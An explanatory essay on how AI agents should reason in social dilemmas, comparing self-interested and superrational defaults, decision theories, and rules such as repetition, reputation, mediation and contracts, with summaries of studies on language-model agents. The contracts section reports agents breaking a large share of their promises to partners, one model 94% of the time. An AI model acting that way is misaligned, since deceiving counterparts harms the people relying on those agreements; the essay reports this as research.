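# Self-interested and superrational cooperation as defaults for AI agents

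## The choice between two ways of reasoning about other agents

An AI agent is a program that acts on its own to pursue a user's goal, for instance by negotiating a purchase. When two agents meet, the best action for each often depends on what the other will do, and designers can build agents to predict this in different ways. A self-interested agent maximises its own payoff and treats the other agent's choice as independent of its own. A superrational agent also maximises its own payoff, but assumes that an equally rational agent facing the same problem will choose as it does. In many situations the two kinds of agent act identically. They act differently in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two self-interested agents defect and two superrational agents cooperate.

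### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess at the other's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives another version that is easier to put numbers on. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each must hand over their cap or keep it, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps (cooperate), each ends up with 2. If both keep them (defect), each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that player is left with nothing and the other has both caps, worth 3.

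| Payoffs (Bill, Rose) | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill earns one point more by defecting, whatever Rose does. He gets 3 instead of 2 if she cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Bill can work this out from his own payoffs, without guessing how likely Rose is to cooperate. If that probability is *q*, cooperating earns him 2*q* on average and defecting earns him 1 + 2*q*, so the gap is 1 for every value of *q*. This calculation assumes that *q* is the same whichever choice Bill makes, and superrationality rejects that assumption.

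Rose is in the same position as Bill, so both defect. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. A player who cooperates can gain 1 by switching to defection, whatever the other player does, while a player who switches away from mutual defection falls from 1 to 0. Two self-interested players therefore get 1 each when they could have had 2 each, and Flood and Dresher seem to have seen this as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. This reasoning applies to a one-shot game. In repeated play, players can reward or punish each other in later rounds, which can make cooperation worthwhile even for the self-interested.

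### Zero-sum games and self-interest

Defecting is different from seeing the world as zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the total never changes. In the cap game, the total is 4 if both players cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. This makes it a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The game in the same table becomes zero-sum if Bill and Rose care only about their lead over each other, not about how much they get. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that this change turns any two-player game into a zero-sum one. A lone defector now scores 3 and a lone cooperator −3. Mutual cooperation used to be better for both players than mutual defection, but now both outcomes are worth 0 to each player, so they gain nothing by cooperating.

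Caution is correct in such a game. The cautious rule, maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is defection, which cannot score below 0, whereas cooperation can score −3. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that maximin strategies are equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games. Intuitively, a rational opponent in such a game is trying to minimise your score, so planning for the worst means predicting their behaviour accurately. Outside zero-sum games, the opponent may be happy for you to do well.

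In the original cap game, maximin and self-interest both lead to defection, which probably explains why people confuse them. They lead to different choices if a lone defector earns 1 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. A self-interested player who expects the other to cooperate now cooperates too, because that earns 2 instead of 1. A maximin player still defects, since cooperating could earn 0. Self-interest is thus compatible with cooperation whenever cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is hard because cooperating is never the best reply there. However, maximin players do not always earn less in non-zero-sum games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which two maximin players each earn more than two players at a Nash equilibrium, and they prove that such games are not isolated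 coincidences when at least one player has three or more options.

Pure conflict is rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites a classification of two-player games in which each player has two options. There are 144 such games if they are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. A third player usually adds more common interest, because two of the three can gain by working together against the other. AI research has nonetheless tended to study chess, Go and two-player poker, partly because such games are tractable. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to research on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

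In a mixed-motive game, two agents that want almost the same thing can still both end up with a poor outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service whose quality equals that of its weaker part. Each agent values the overall quality and gets a small bonus for supplying the lower-quality part. If they tie, they split the bonus. With quality levels from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 4, both agents could earn 9 by choosing 7. But an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 earns 10. The other agent then gains by undercutting in turn, and the only equilibrium is quality 0, where each earns 2. The same result can hold with a bonus that is tiny relative to the range of qualities.

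### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1983) coined the word "superrational" in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, from his columns for *Scientific American*. Superrational players are all rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end. Each takes into account that the others are superrational too. Hofstadter thought this regress collapsed into a single step because the players are in a symmetric situation, so correct reasoning leads them all to the same choice.

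In the cap game, the argument for cooperating starts from the fact that Bill and Rose face the same problem and have only reasoning to go on. Every rational thinker accepts a valid argument, so if Bill and Rose can reach a decision by reasoning at all, they will reach the same one. This rules out the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. Either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Bill prefers 2, so he cooperates, and Rose does the same for the same reason.

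Hofstadter specified players who care only about their own points and told them to disregard guilt and morality, so the case for cooperating does not depend on kindness. If both players cooperate with the same probability *p*, each expects 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p* points. This is highest when both cooperate for certain, so randomising does not help.

The argument doesn't require Bill's choice to influence Rose's, though to many people it sounds as if it does. Hofstadter answered this objection with an example from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Suppose one of them first writes 49, assumes the other has done the same, then finds and corrects the mistake. That child now expects the other to have written 39. The correction changes the child's belief about the other's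 answer without changing that answer. On this view, Bill can reason the same way even if Rose has already sealed her decision in an envelope.

The rule does not recommend cooperating with everyone. Hofstadter accepted that players who regard their decision as independent of the others' should defect, and a superrational player who knows that the partner is merely self-interested will also defect, because their answers will not match. The argument also has a gap, because a defender of dominance can agree that Bill and Rose will reason alike but hold that both will conclude "defect". The two sides disagree about whether Bill may use the sameness of their answers as a premise while he is still deciding. Hofstadter put the idea to friends, and later to readers through a lottery, but he never published a full theory of it, according to LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI.

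### Three decision theories and two copies of one program

Philosophers have examined the disputed premise more carefully in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The clearest test case is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. The two copies run on separate machines and exchange no messages, but each knows the other is a copy.

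Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Neither copy's choice can affect the other's, so a CDT agent assigns the same probability to its twin cooperating whichever option it is considering. Defection then has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperation, as it did for Bill. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and earn 1. A CDT agent can accept that its own cooperation would be strong evidence that its twin cooperates too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help produce it. The self-interested agent reasons about other players in the same way.

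Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had performed. A copy that learned it had cooperated could infer that its twin had too, for a payoff of 2, whereas learning it had defected would imply that both had defected, for a payoff of 1. EDT also covers imperfect copies, because it weights each outcome by the probability of the other agent's move given one's own. Let *m* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whether that is to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*m*, and defecting has *m* + 3(1 − *m*), or 3 − 2*m*, so cooperation is better when *m* exceeds three quarters. If *m* is 0.9, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. If *m* is 0.6, it is 1.2 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting.

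More recently, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The paper compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine only one of them returning a different sum. An FDT agent thinks about its twin in the same way. It gets 2 if their shared procedure outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so it cooperates.

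EDT and FDT agree about exact copies but disagree about which correlations should count. The standard illustration is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. A simple EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents who enjoy smoking go ahead, because the lesion does not run their decision procedure and so their choice cannot affect it. Similarly, an EDT agent may cooperate with another AI agent because their past choices have matched, whereas an FDT agent needs reason to think that the match comes from shared reasoning. Hofstadter's example of the schoolchildren is closer to a case of shared reasoning than to one of matching past choices.

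### Why designers of AI agents face the question

For most of its history this puzzle was hypothetical, because nobody meets an exact psychological duplicate. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that programs, by contrast, are normally copied, so different people may send copies or near-copies of one agent to act for them against each other. Many users also choose the same few most capable models. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, report that the same family of large language models (LLMs) already commonly powers the agents on both sides of a strategic interaction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise considers the prospect of vast numbers of agents built on shared models, and suggests that awareness of their similarity could help them coordinate with little communication.

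Exact copies will still be unusual. Kundu and colleagues note that two LLM agents would need the same model, weight compression, surrounding software and instructions. The realistic case is a near-copy with a different user, so the size of *m* matters in practice.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents based on Claude models buy and sell their belongings. In the run that counted, one model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everybody. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. The same model was therefore on both sides of each bargain, with real goods at stake, although haggling over used goods is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

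A designer, unlike a player, decides how the agent will reason before it meets anyone, and this matters even to people who accept CDT. Some of them concede that it can be rational to cultivate in advance a disposition to act in a way they would call irrational at the moment of choice. A developer whose program will play both sides of the cap game can justify cooperation by causal reasoning alone, because installing it causes both copies to cooperate, and each user gets 2 instead of 1. The argument is weaker when the other side runs a rival's program, because the developer's decision no longer determines both choices. Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that the designer's perspective may be the appropriate one, since people do in fact design agents, but they also want a theory of how the agent itself should reason.

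An agent's default, which is how it behaves when nobody has told it how to treat its partner, is set at this design stage. Agents need one because a user who asks for a cheap flight will seldom say whether the airline's agent deserves cooperation. Built-in tendencies may matter a good deal even when users do express a view. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or on the prices they got, after adjusting for these sellers' higher asking prices. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one pilot among one company's staff. Kundu and colleagues came closer to measuring a default when they gave nine LLMs a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without mentioning how alike the players were. Eight of the nine defected essentially every time.

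## The case for self-interested agents under good rules

Some researchers think an agent should pursue the interests of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. They would resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing the game so that cooperating serves those interests, rather than by training away the defection that Kundu and colleagues observed. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of a user who shares banking credentials with an agent. The user does not want the agent to give the money to charity, however good its intentions, or to accept a poor deal because the other side asked nicely. On this view, agents should cooperate when both sides gain, and otherwise only if their users tell them to.

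*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) reaches a similar position out of concern about corporate power. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect agents run by the large platform companies to favour those companies' own products and advertisers, so they want each user to have an agent that works for that user alone. They compare this agent to a lawyer, who represents one client, rather than a matchmaker, who goes between two. Whoever designs the market then has to make it fair between users. For instance, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses giving every user the same initial amount of a virtual currency, so that their agents bargain with equal purchasing power.

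Using good rules to get self-interested agents to cooperate is attractive mainly because it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. A developer can instruct a model to be generous, or fine-tune it (train it further) on moral decisions, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CoopEval* that both methods depend on users and developers choosing to apply them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde adds that platform operators may have little control over the goals of the agents that interact there, and that agents may stop following an instruction to sacrifice payoff under stronger optimisation. A rule that makes cooperation the best reply also works on agents that care only about their own score.

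Tewolde and colleagues study four such rules, which they call cooperation mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. The rules add no payoff from outside, and players can still make any move they could in the original game. Some familiar aids to cooperation don't help here, because Bill still earns 1 more by defecting even if he and Rose only talk beforehand, Rose commits to her move first, or a third party recommends a move to each.

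### Repetition

Suppose Bill and Rose play the cap game repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *δ* that another follows. Rose plays grim trigger, which means she cooperates until Bill defects and always defects after that. If Bill always cooperates, he earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + …, or 2/(1 − *δ*). If he defects now, he earns 3 this round. After that, the best he can do is keep defecting, which earns him 1 per round, so his expected total is 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

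Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so *δ*, the chance of another round, must be at least one half. In terms of the payoffs, this threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), where the numerator is what Bill gains by defecting once and the denominator is the difference between his payoffs when he alone defects and when both players defect. At *δ* = 0.8 the game lasts five rounds on average, and Bill expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. At *δ* = 0.4 he expects about 3.3 from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting.

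Rose's threat is credible because once both players have switched to defection, neither gains by switching back. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including after someone has defected. It is harsh, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move and did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, is more forgiving.

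The players must not know which round is the last. In a known final round, neither player has future rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the only equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed, known end is defection in every period. They also show that a small chance that the other player is "irrational" can restore cooperation in a long game with a known end.

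### The folk theorem and the choice among equilibria

Grim trigger can support many outcomes besides steady cooperation. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone published it, covers any average payoffs that the players can jointly produce and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. If the game is likely enough to continue, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the same for subgame perfect equilibria in two-player games, and in larger games under an extra condition.

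In the cap game the floor is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. Suppose Rose always cooperates, while Bill repeats a cycle of cooperating twice and then defecting once. Bill averages 7/3 per round and Rose 4/3. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever and get 1 per round. With *δ* close to 1, Rose does better by keeping to the pattern than by departing from it, so the pattern is an equilibrium. The same pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, as is permanent defection by both.

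This abundance of equilibria is a problem for a designer. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each agent may play its part in an equilibrium that slightly favours it, and that the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. For example, two agents that each expect to be the one allowed an occasional defection will soon punish each other. In the experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, standard learning algorithms learned mutual defection even in repeated games, where better equilibria were available. Good rules make cooperation possible for self-interested agents, but something else has to lead the agents to it.

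### Reputation

Many agents will meet a given partner only once. A reputation system provides a public record in place of a shared history, so that an agent's next partner can punish a defection. Buyers on an online marketplace use such a record when they look up a seller's ratings.

A player's record can be hard to interpret. Suppose Bill meets Carol and sees that she defected in her last game. She may have cheated an honest partner or punished a cheat. If Bill treats both cases alike, players who punish cheats will be punished themselves, and they will stop doing it. Tewolde and colleagues solve this in their proof with a rule known as standing. Everyone starts with the label "good". A player becomes "bad" by defecting against a good partner, but defecting against a bad partner doesn't change the player's label. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. A cheat gains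 1 once and then loses the benefit of cooperation with everybody, so the calculation is much the same as for repetition. But to apply the rule, Bill must also see whom Carol was playing, whom that player had played before, and so on.

Reputation also needs institutions that AI agents mostly lack. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that credit ratings and courts depend on legal identity, and that no comparable registration system exists for agents. Wyse and colleagues note that anyone can start and shut down an agent at will, so it may have no stable reputation to protect. An agent might also erase or falsify its record. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result that when players can manipulate records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, though it can sometimes survive among players with medium-length lives.

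### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that publishes a plan in advance and makes the decision for any player who delegates it. In the cap game, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

If Rose delegates, Bill gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by acting for himself and defecting, and 0 by acting for himself and cooperating. If Rose acts for herself, the mediator defects for Bill, which is his best reply. Delegating is therefore never worse for Bill than acting for himself, and it is better whenever Rose delegates. The players don't need a second round or a belief that they think alike, but they do need a mediator that will carry out exactly the plan it announced.

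### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs by attaching payments to actions. Suppose Bill and Rose agree that each will pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. If only Rose cooperates, Bill's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5 and Rose's rises from 0 to 1.5.

| Payoffs (Bill, Rose) under the contract | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
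| Bill defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Bill now earns half a point more by cooperating, whatever Rose does, so cooperation strictly dominates defection. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because a player gains 1 by defecting. At exactly 1, Bill would be indifferent. If both players cooperate, no net payment changes hands, and each gets the 2 they couldn't reach before.

A contract binds the players only if both accept its terms. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that players do not end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each promises payments unilaterally. Contracts also require a form of payment that is worth about as much to the receiver as to the giver. Money usually qualifies, but an object its owner is emotionally attached to may not.

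### CoopEval: do language models use these rules?

Tewolde and colleagues proved a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium, and some other combination of actions would leave every player strictly better off. With mediation or contracts, the players can achieve the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. They can also do so with repetition, or with reputation based on full records, if another round is likely enough. All the proofs resemble grim trigger, in which everyone follows the better plan, but if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

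So in principle the four mechanisms are equally capable. The researchers tested whether language models can use them in four social dilemmas. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the cap game. The second was the Traveler's Dilemma with prices from 2 to 5, an undercutting contest like the one between Conitzer and Oesterheld's two service providers. The third was a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The last was a three-player public goods game, in which the group multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally. Each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider earns 2.

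Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. All date from 2025 or earlier. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels so that models could not just recognise a famous game. The models played every possible match-up three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random every round. In total, they made more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8, well above the threshold of one half, and models saw the three most recent rounds. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use.

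The researchers rescaled payoffs so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant full cooperation. They also ran replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average grow in share. The simulation started with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average score, equal shares | Average score after selection | Average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, equal shares |
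|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.77 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not computed | 1.41 |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.227 | not computed | 1.36 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.84 |

Without a mechanism, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, and this lowered its payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its average payoff was 0.72, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

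Scores differed most sharply between repetition and reputation. The score was 0.587 when the same partners kept meeting. It fell to 0.321 when partners changed and models saw only the current partner's record, and to 0.227 when they also saw the records of earlier partners. Yet the standing rule requires this fuller information. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Lowering the chance of another round tended to raise cooperation, although in theory it should weaken the incentive to cooperate. The models do not seem to have followed anything like the strategy in the proof.

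Repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only about a third in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Contracts recovered at least 70% in all four games. Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier to understand than others, because a contract spells out the new incentives, whereas under a reputation system the agent has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. One good proposal was often enough for all the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the contracts that models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case and sometimes better. The models mostly explained their decisions in terms of their own payoff and equilibrium play, as this view of agents would predict.

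Selection widened the gap in scores between games with and without rules. Without rules, it drove out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the score fell to 0.021. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it favoured models that sustained cooperation with one another, and scores rose to 0.99 or more. This supports the claim that good rules can survive competition, but selection could change only the shares of six fixed models. The experiment did not train new agents to exploit the rules, and the paper leaves tests with purpose-built agents to future work.

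Contracts also redistributed payoffs, and not always in favour of the more capable models. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it could have earned from full cooperation alone. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. By this view's standard, an agent that signs contracts too readily fails its principal.

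Tewolde cautions that these results compare particular implementations. For example, the voting procedure may have helped mediation and contracts, and a reputation system might do much better if it gave agents an agreed norm for reading records.

### Contracts in a longer game

Wyse and colleagues tested contracts in a game with many more outcomes than the four in the cap game. Two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and each player starts with chips mostly of one colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points and every leftover chip earns 5. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Across six models, players broke an average of 32% of them, with Claude Haiku 4.5 breaking 1% and Qwen3-30B breaking 94%.

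Giving players a contract that a program enforced raised their joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished 79% of the time with this contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a contract in ordinary language. For the ordinary-language contract, another model judged at each turn whether the agreement covered a move. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and on average both covered too few. But players with an ordinary-language contract proposed and accepted fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often giving the contract as their reason for refusing, and so finished less often than players with no contract.

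On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, programmed contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Total welfare rose, but a principal represented by the stronger agent got no significant benefit from signing. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models failed to spot favourable routes that a contract would have opened. If so, the agents were not yet pursuing their own interests very well. The study ran most models only once per board, and none of them is a current frontier model.

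### Where the rules run out

Self-interested and superrational agents both cooperate under a contract like Bill and Rose's, so the choice of default hardly matters until the agents face a situation with no adequate rule, where a self-interested agent goes back to defecting. Gaps in the rules are therefore a more serious problem for this view than for its rivals.

Some games happen only once, so there is no later round in which to punish a defector. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war. Mediators and contracts can work in a single round, but only if both sides accept an authority that can enforce them. Rivals without such an authority can sometimes disarm by taking turns giving up options and checking each step before the next. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this does not always lead to a good outcome, and that it is computationally hard to determine whether it can.

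Cooperation can also disappear suddenly. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when *δ* is below one half, but at one half many others appear, including steady cooperation. A slightly shorter expected relationship can therefore remove all cooperation among agents that calculate correctly. Conitzer and Oesterheld report the same pattern in a model of players on a social network, where news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation fell suddenly from all the players to none.

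Finally, nobody can write a rule for every event. Wyse and colleagues expect precise contracts like theirs to do less well in volatile settings, where the parties cannot foresee every outcome, and a proof shows that incomplete contracts leave a welfare loss. Hadfield and Koh observe that people cope with gaps through relational contracts, informal understandings that hold because both sides value the future relationship. The parties use shared norms to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question how to build AI agents that can fill gaps in this way. Agents that optimise a narrow target, such as the number of customers served, may have no obvious way to compensate each other for a favour.

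## The case for superrational agents

Two superrational agents can cooperate in a one-shot game without a mediator or contract, where self-interested agents would defect, if they have good reason to think that they decide alike. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make cooperation rational. How widely the argument applies in practice depends on how similar the agents are and whether the game puts them in the same position.

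### The argument

The argument assumes that two agents who face the same problem and reason in the same way will make the same choice. In the cap game, the agents acting for Bill and Rose will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and each prefers mutual cooperation out of self-interest. Because a superrational agent is still selfish, it will defect against a partner that always cooperates, since that partner's choice doesn't come from reasoning they share. A user who worries about an agent giving money away therefore has little reason to fear superrationality itself. The risk is that an agent wrongly believes its partner reasons as it does, in which case it could end up with 0.

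If an agent is tempted to defect because it now expects its partner to cooperate, a partner similar enough to cooperate when the agent does will have the same second thoughts. Hofstadter (1985) illustrates this in *Metamagical Themas* with two friends who have the same taste in music. Two concerts are on at the same time, and you would like your friend Jane to go to the lesser one and tell you about it. Her report would be valuable because she hears music as you do, but for the same reason she will go to the better concert too.

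### Agents that are only partly alike

Most agents will meet near-copies at best, so the premise that two agents will choose alike is rarely strictly true. Kundu and colleagues therefore give each pair of agents a similarity value *b*, between 0 and 1. This is the probability, from one agent's point of view, that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change. Otherwise the other keeps its current strategy. A strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, when every agent uses it, none can gain by switching, given that the others may switch too.

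For two players, let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from using strategy *x* against strategy *y*. Then *s* is a similarity equilibrium if *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *bs*′ + (1 − *b*)*s*) for every alternative *s*′. The expression *bs*′ + (1 − *b*)*s* describes a partner that moves to *s*′ with probability *b* and otherwise stays with *s*.

Suppose both agents in the cap game are set to cooperate, and Bill's agent considers defecting. If it does, Rose's agent also defects with probability *b*, giving Bill 1, and otherwise still cooperates, giving him 3. His expected payoff from defecting is *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*. If both agents are instead set to defect and Bill's switches to cooperating, he gets 2 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise.

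| Starting point | Payoff from staying | Average payoff from switching | Equilibrium when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3 − 2*b* | *b* ≥ 1/2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2*b* | *b* ≤ 1/2 |

When *b* is above one half, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium. This is an advantage over repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, which all leave universal defection as an equilibrium. The threshold falls as cooperation becomes more valuable. If mutual cooperation were worth 10 and lone defection 11, any *b* above one tenth would be enough.

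The threshold of one half for *b* is consistent with the three quarters that EDT required earlier for *m*, the probability that the two agents' choices match. In the cap game, an agent always loses 1 by cooperating and always gains 2 if its partner cooperates. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if, compared with defecting, it raises the probability that the partner cooperates by more than one half. In the new model, that increase is *b*. In the old one, the partner cooperates with probability *m* if the agent cooperates and 1 − *m* if it defects, so the increase is 2*m* − 1, which exceeds one half when *m* exceeds three quarters.

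A high rate of agreement in past behaviour is not enough to justify cooperation, which matters to anyone who uses that behaviour to estimate similarity. Two agents that each cooperate at random 95% of the time, independently of each other, will make the same choice in about 90% of their games. Yet neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's, so *b* is 0 and both should defect.

At *b* = 0, nobody follows a player who switches, so a similarity equilibrium is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. At *b* = 1, everybody follows, so the players compare only outcomes in which they all do the same thing, and an equilibrium must be the best of these. Kundu and colleagues also prove that when *n* players are all similar to degree *b*, each player's payoff in any similarity equilibrium is at most *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) below their payoff in the best symmetric outcome, where *R* is the difference between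 that player's highest and lowest possible payoffs.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With *b* = 0.9, the possible shortfall is 10% of *R* for two players, or 0.3 points in the cap game. For ten players it is 61% of *R*, because the other nine all follow a switch only 39% of the time. These are worst cases, and outcomes are much better in some games. In the public goods game from *CoopEval*, everyone contributes in the only similarity equilibrium once *b* passes a threshold, which is one half for three players and never exceeds two thirds for any number of players.

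When *b* is strictly between 0 and 1, a game may have no similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues construct a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which players get 1 for matching, 2 for winning and −2 for losing. From any shared choice, switching to the option that beats it yields 2 − *b* on average, which is more than 1, so players always have a reason to switch. Choosing at random does not produce an equilibrium either. The Traveler's Dilemma with prices from 2 to 5 also has no similarity equilibrium when *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5. Symmetric games with two players and two actions, such as the cap game, always have one, but a designer cannot count on one in general.

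### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer reached the same solution as the *b* = 1 case in a different way. *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (Roemer 2017) defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as the strategy that each player would like everyone to play. In the cap game, that strategy is to cooperate. Like Hofstadter, Roemer separates cooperation from altruism. Two people may build a house together because each needs shelter, even if neither cares about the other's needs.

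Roemer proves that this rule gives efficient results in symmetric games where more of an activity by one player always hurts the others, or always helps them. A result is efficient if no other combination of strategies makes someone better off and nobody worse off. For example, suppose identical fishers share a lake, and each one's fishing reduces the others' catch. Suppose also that some unequal pattern of fishing were at least as good for everyone as the Kantian one, and better for someone. The person who fishes least in that pattern would do better still if everybody else cut back to the same level. Since the fishers are identical, they would all prefer this common level to the Kantian level. That is impossible, because the Kantian level is by definition the common level they like best.

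Hofstadter's players cooperate because they predict that the others will choose as they do, whereas Roemer's players follow a moral rule about how to choose and need to trust others to follow it too. This trust comes from experience or social convention, and Roemer concedes that in a truly one-shot game without it, the rational solution is the Nash equilibrium. His theory therefore supports superrationality less than his formula suggests. However, agents that run the same code might not need a history of trust, because the shared code gives them grounds to expect the same choice.

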